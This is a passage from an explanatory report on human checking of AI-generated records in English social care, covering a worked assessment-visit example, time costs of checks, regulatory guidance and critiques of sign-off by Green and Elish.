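An organisation can prevent some errors by deciding in advance what staff may use AI for. Lacey reports that councils wanted help distinguishing transcription from inference. A social worker can use the recording to check an AI-generated note that a client has fallen twice, but not to establish whether the client "lacks insight into her needs", because that is a conclusion the tool has drawn. Participants worried that such conclusions would influence a social worker's judgement even when the social worker was formally responsible for the decision.

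Riskier tasks need more checking. The British Association of Social Workers' *Generative AI and Social Work* (2025) tells readers to check recommendations based on assessment notes more closely than the transcript of a routine meeting. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) says that there is little evidence so far that generative AI can write truly personalised care plans, and that a member of staff must review any plan it produces.

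For tools that answer staff questions, dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* offers a practical test. The digital agency dxw spent three months with England's Department for Education building an AI assistant for a team of experts who answer questions from regional officers. They concluded that an assistant is most likely to help when the answer to all five of these questions is yes:

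- Does the written guidance answer the questions that come in?
- Is the guidance long?
- Does it cover a single subject?
- Do the questions take some time to answer?
- Do the users know the subject, and are they reasonably confident with AI?

The last question matters because users have to recognise a wrong answer. This is also a reason not to give the tool to beginners, although they often gain most from AI help. The Department for Education's experts used the assistant to find passages in national guidance, then applied local knowledge that the assistant lacked.

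A complete ban is hard to enforce outside a narrow area such as child protection in Victoria. In a 2025 survey described in Social Work England's *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*, 24% of 155 social workers said they had used generative AI without direction from their employer, though people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. Lacey's participants thought withholding AI could push staff towards unsupervised tools. BASW warns that social workers who use AI without permission are more liable for its errors.

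### A care assessment visit, from recording to record

The example below is invented, except for the times without checks, which come from a real pilot. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), an AI tool in Swindon cut the average assessment conversation from 90 minutes to 30, and the write-up from four hours to one and a half.

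A council lets staff use an AI transcription tool to summarise visits, but not to judge whether someone needs support. A social worker visits Mrs Kaur, who is 79 and lives alone, and the tool's draft summary ends with "Mrs Kaur does not appear to need formal care". Under the council's rule, the social worker can delete the sentence without having to decide whether it is true.

Before opening the draft, the social worker spent three minutes listing the main needs and risks, including that Mrs Kaur had stopped bathing because she was afraid of falling. The draft left this out, so the social worker added it.

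She then marks every name, date, number, need and risk in the draft and checks each one against the matching part of the recording. The draft mentions one fall at Christmas, but Mrs Kaur said she had fallen three times since Christmas.

To find other omissions, the social worker has to start from the transcript rather than the summary. She marks each need, risk and wish in the transcript, then looks for it in the summary. While the social worker was packing up, Mrs Kaur mentioned that she often skips meals at weekends. Neither the draft nor the social worker's list includes this.

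At sign-off, the software prompts the social worker to confirm the client's name, date of birth and date of visit, and to record which checks she has done. She sees that the date of birth is wrong and realises she was about to file the summary under another Mrs Kaur. A single "approve" button would not have led her to check.

The council requires a manager to also read any summary that involves a serious risk, such as repeated falls. The manager reads the passages on which the main risks are based and considers whether the proposed support follows from them. In this case, the summary now records the missed meals, but the social worker has proposed no help with them.

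In a **sampled audit**, someone who has not worked on the case compares one in every 20 summaries with its recording. The auditor checks Mrs Kaur's summary and finds that it lists her daughter's back pain as Mrs Kaur's. The auditor has the record corrected and tells the social worker who missed the error.

Twice a year, a central team runs a **bias audit** by putting a large set of old records through the tool with the client's sex swapped, as Rickman did. The team finds that the tool writes "manages well" more often about women, which nobody could have learned from Mrs Kaur's summary alone. The team also compares audit results between groups of clients, such as people who speak English as a second language. This requires auditing extra cases from smaller groups. If only 30 of 300 audited summaries came from such clients, an error rate of 10% instead of 5% would mean about three errors instead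 of one or two, which could easily be chance.

The system logs the AI's draft, the final version and the name of the person who approved it. The final version states that AI helped to write it. The Care Act 2014 requires councils to give people a written record of their assessment. When Mrs Kaur reads hers, she sees that her daughter said she takes her tablets without help. The summary reports the daughter accurately, but Mrs Kaur often forgets her tablets, and she tells the council so.

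### Time for the checks, and the errors they miss

| Check | Time per visit | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the task | None | The wrong number of falls |
| Notes before the draft | 3 min | The skipped meals, which the social worker forgot |
| Each fact against its source | 15 min | The bathing problem, which isn't in the draft |
| The full record against the summary | 15 min | The forgotten tablets, which nobody mentioned |
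| Sign-off | 2 min | The back pain, which the social worker had overlooked |
| Second reader | 20 min, serious risks only | The skipped meals, if they were missing from the summary and the manager did not open the transcript |
| Sampled audit | 3 min on average | Any error in the 19 summaries outside the sample |
| Bias audit | Central team's time | A wrong fact about one client |
| Log and client's copy | 1 min | A mistake the client doesn't notice |

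These times assume that the draft links to the recording and has 20 facts to check at 45 seconds each. Half an hour of conversation is about 4,500 words, which takes 15 minutes to read at 300 words a minute. An audit takes an hour, or three minutes per visit spread over 20 visits.

The checks take 39 minutes for an ordinary visit and 59 with a second reader. If the tool saves two and a half hours on the write-up, as in Swindon, the council would save nearly two hours after checking, or about an hour and a half with a second reader. The saving would be larger if Swindon's figure of an hour and a half already includes some checking. But this was one council's pilot, and the department's announcement gives no accuracy figures. A conversation that is an hour shorter also gives clients less time to mention problems, and checking the write-up against the recording won't reveal problems they had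 no chance to mention.

A second reader catches fewer errors if they rely on the first. If a social worker misses one error in three and a manager who checks independently catches half of those, one error in six gets through. If the manager instead trusts the signature, skims the summary and catches only one in ten of the missed errors, three errors in ten get through.

### Rules for social workers

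Professional rules make social workers responsible for their records, whatever tool they use. Islington Council's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in adult social care* applies the standards of Social Work England, the profession's regulator, which require social workers to be accountable for their practice and to keep clear, accurate and up-to-date records. The British Association of Social Workers says that accountability for using AI output "ultimately sits with you as the social worker", but it expects employers to provide training and clear guidance and to appoint a senior practitioner to oversee ethical use.

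Research commissioned by Social Work England found that in some workplaces it was unclear whether the social worker, the line manager or the software's developer was accountable for what the AI wrote. The regulator has endorsed the researchers' recommendations, including that it consider updating its standards. Social Work England's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice* reports a debate about whether detailed guidance would contradict the principle that social workers are accountable for their own use of AI. The two can be compatible, because a social worker can be responsible for a note and still benefit from being told to read the transcript for omissions.

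In November 2026, the government published its first guidance on AI for both children's and adults' social care in England. It is mainly for councils and covers governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) states that the guidance is non-statutory, so it creates no new legal duties.

Care providers also answer to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and adult social care in England. In *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, CQC expects providers to monitor AI output continuously and have ways of dealing with any harm, and acknowledges that human oversight can add to staff workload. CQC does not approve particular tools, and whether a provider uses AI does not determine its rating. A briefing on the website of VODG, a body for voluntary organisations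 that support disabled people, expresses doubt that CQC can yet assess AI oversight consistently. If it cannot, a provider with a thorough audit and one with an unread policy could get similar inspection results.

### NHS England's rules for transcription tools

Health staff have more detailed instructions. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires them to check the tool's notes every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and correct any mistakes before the notes enter the record. If the tool has translated a consultation, someone who understands the language may need to check the translation. Staff must also tell patients about the tool at the start and respect a refusal.

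NHS England suggests ending letters with a line saying that an ambient scribe helped to write them and that the professional responsible for the content has reviewed them. Later readers can then see that AI was involved, which the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted for care records. However, the line doesn't show how long the professional spent on the review.

The rules on recordings are hard to reconcile with auditing. Once a professional has signed off the summary, the organisation may delete the recording and transcript unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. NHS England suggests wording for organisations to tell patients that this material will be deleted after the check. An organisation that promises this to every patient will have nothing to compare the notes with later. To audit them, it would need to keep a random sample of the material for a limited time and tell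 patients so.

NHS England's guidance for organisations, *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, calls for ongoing audits using data collected independently of the supplier. It lists overreliance and automation bias among the risks and warns that the tools may perform poorly with some accents and speech impairments. It also says an NHS organisation may remain liable for a patient's claim even when the supplier's product was at fault. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that NHS England has urged organisations to train staff and set policies before adopting the tools.

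### Civil servants and lawyers

The Government Digital Service's draft page for UK civil servants, *Using AI ethically and sustainably*, lists what to check in AI output. Staff must confirm that the information is correct, for example by asking for sources and checking figures, and that the text treats groups fairly and avoids stereotypes. They must also tell people that they used AI. The list doesn't mention checking for omissions, and asking for sources helps only if someone opens them.

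Lawyers face much heavier penalties. In June 2025, the High Court in London ruled on two cases involving invented case citations. In one, Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey, a barrister representing a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on AI research done by his client, who had no legal training.

The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, including research they receive from someone else. Penalties range from public criticism to proceedings for contempt of court. The judges said guidance alone was not enough. They told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, and warned that future hearings would examine whether they had. Individual lawyers are still answerable for their citations, but managers are now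 also answerable for the checking process.

### Meaningful human involvement and the EU AI Act

Data protection law sets a separate test for important decisions about people, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in making it, and merely having someone click "approve" is not meaningful involvement. People affected by solely automated decisions of this kind have extra protections, including the right to contest them.

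The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, expects human reviewers to consider all the relevant information and to have the authority and competence to go against the AI's recommendation. If they routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they assessed its output, the regulator may treat the decisions as solely automated. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of careless review, since a careful reviewer will also agree with an accurate tool most of the time. A record of which sources the reviewer opened would be better evidence.

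This test would apply only if the council used AI to decide what support Mrs Kaur gets, because her summary is not itself a decision. The legal duty to keep personal data accurate applies to the summary either way.

The EU's AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, which include some that public bodies use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, override their output, stop them and remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

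Naming automation bias in law may lead developers to test for it, but being aware of the bias is weak protection against it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who had been warned that an AI might lead them to discriminate followed it as often as other professionals followed a fair AI. The Act will probably not treat most note-taking tools as high-risk, since it exempts many systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks. A council in England is also outside the EU, although its supplier may have to comply to sell in the EU.

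### The policies of advice bodies and a council

According to dxw, the local Citizens Advice offices in Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford had three rules for AI: build their own tool instead of using a general service, train it on trusted data, and keep a human in the loop instead of opening the tool to the public. Money Advice Trust requires staff to review every AI-drafted letter at National Debtline, but is still deciding how much oversight it needs. Islington bases its procedures on the standards that social workers already have to meet.

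The Citizens Advice rules prevent more errors before anyone starts checking, because they limit which information the tool draws on. Islington's approach is easier to apply to new tools, but depends more on each social worker's skill. National Debtline's policy has the advantage of measured error rates, which the charity could use to work out how long a review needs to take. The three policies could be combined, since a restricted tool still makes mistakes and even a competent reviewer needs to know where to look for them.

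After the Department for Education experiment, dxw proposed loosening the Citizens Advice rules. It suggested that a well-configured general service can be good enough, and that an LLM can do some small parts of a larger task as well as a person. This is plausible for finding a paragraph in a long manual, but an organisation should still measure the tool's errors on that task before removing the human check.

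### The case against sign-off

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, they assume that people can provide the required oversight, although the evidence suggests that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and so follow bad advice and override good advice. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. Officials can answer any criticism by saying that a human makes the final decision, which also shifts blame from those who chose the system to the staff who use it.

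Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead. Before relying on its social workers' sign-off, a council would have to test how many planted errors they catch.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish objects on grounds of fairness. She argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the Air France crash of 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Public accounts stressed the pilots' mistakes, although years of automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

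Social workers could similarly carry a disproportionate share of the risk for AI errors without clearer guidance and evaluation, Ada Lovelace Institute researchers warn (Eichler, 2026). A social worker who signs ten summaries a day does not control which tool the council bought, how often it leaves things out or how many visits they have to make.

### Replies to Green and Elish

Much of Green's evidence concerns algorithms that make predictions, such as how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. A judge cannot look up the right answer when deciding. Reviewing a summary of a visit is easier because the reviewer can compare it with a recording. The law students who checked debt cases with quoted evidence caught most of their assistant's mistakes. But access to the source is not enough. The doctors in Biro's experiment could read each patient's message and still missed two-thirds of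 the errors in the drafted replies.

Imperfect sign-off also stops some serious errors, such as the invented suicidal thoughts that a social worker removed from a client's note. Green's argument undermines the claim that a tool must be safe because someone checks its output, but it doesn't require an organisation to give up such checks.

As for Elish's argument, a named person gives the client someone to question and the reviewer a reason to be careful, and the blame doesn't always stop with that person. After the false report in Victoria, OVIC found that the department had broken the law. In the West Midlands, the home secretary lost confidence in the chief constable, not in the officer who had searched for the match. But these cases became public scandals. A wrong note that comes up only in a social worker's disciplinary hearing may be treated very differently, so employers should put in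 writing which failures they are responsible for.

### When sign-off works

Sign-off is most likely to work when reviewers have enough time, the authority to reject a draft, access to the source and feedback on what they missed. Experiments and past failures provide some support for each condition, but nobody seems to have tested all four together in a care or advice service.

Organisations can easily promise staff time for checks and then fill it with more work. BASW says that any time saved should go to work with clients, not to larger caseloads, but it also reports that one manager wanted to test whether AI would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. In Swindon, a visit and its write-up took five and a half hours before AI. With AI and all the social worker's own checks from the example, two visits would take about five hours and 12 minutes. That leaves 18 minutes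 of the original five and a half hours to travel to the second client, so the checks would probably be cut first.

Authority means that a social worker can discard a draft, write the note by hand or report a fault without being penalised for missing a target. It is of little use to someone who lacks the skill to judge the draft. In Social Work England's research, 86% of the social workers who had graduated in the past five years said their training had not specifically prepared them to use AI in practice. Lacey's participants were particularly worried about students and new staff who use AI before they have learned to record and analyse a case themselves. These staff could write some notes without AI, or have a colleague check their summaries until audits show that they catch most errors themselves.

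The source has to remain available for as long as anyone may need to check against it. The social worker needs the recording on the day, an auditor may need it a month later, and a court may need it after a year. Keeping every recording that long would intrude on clients' privacy, so an organisation may have to decide which cases justify doing so.

Feedback needs the most care, because staff who hear that the drafts are nearly always right may trust them too much, as the students in Jones's experiment did with an adviser with a good record. An auditor should therefore show social workers the specific errors they missed, such as the daughter's back pain in Mrs Kaur's record. Where the audits find few errors, staff could practise on invented drafts with known mistakes, stored separately from clients' files.
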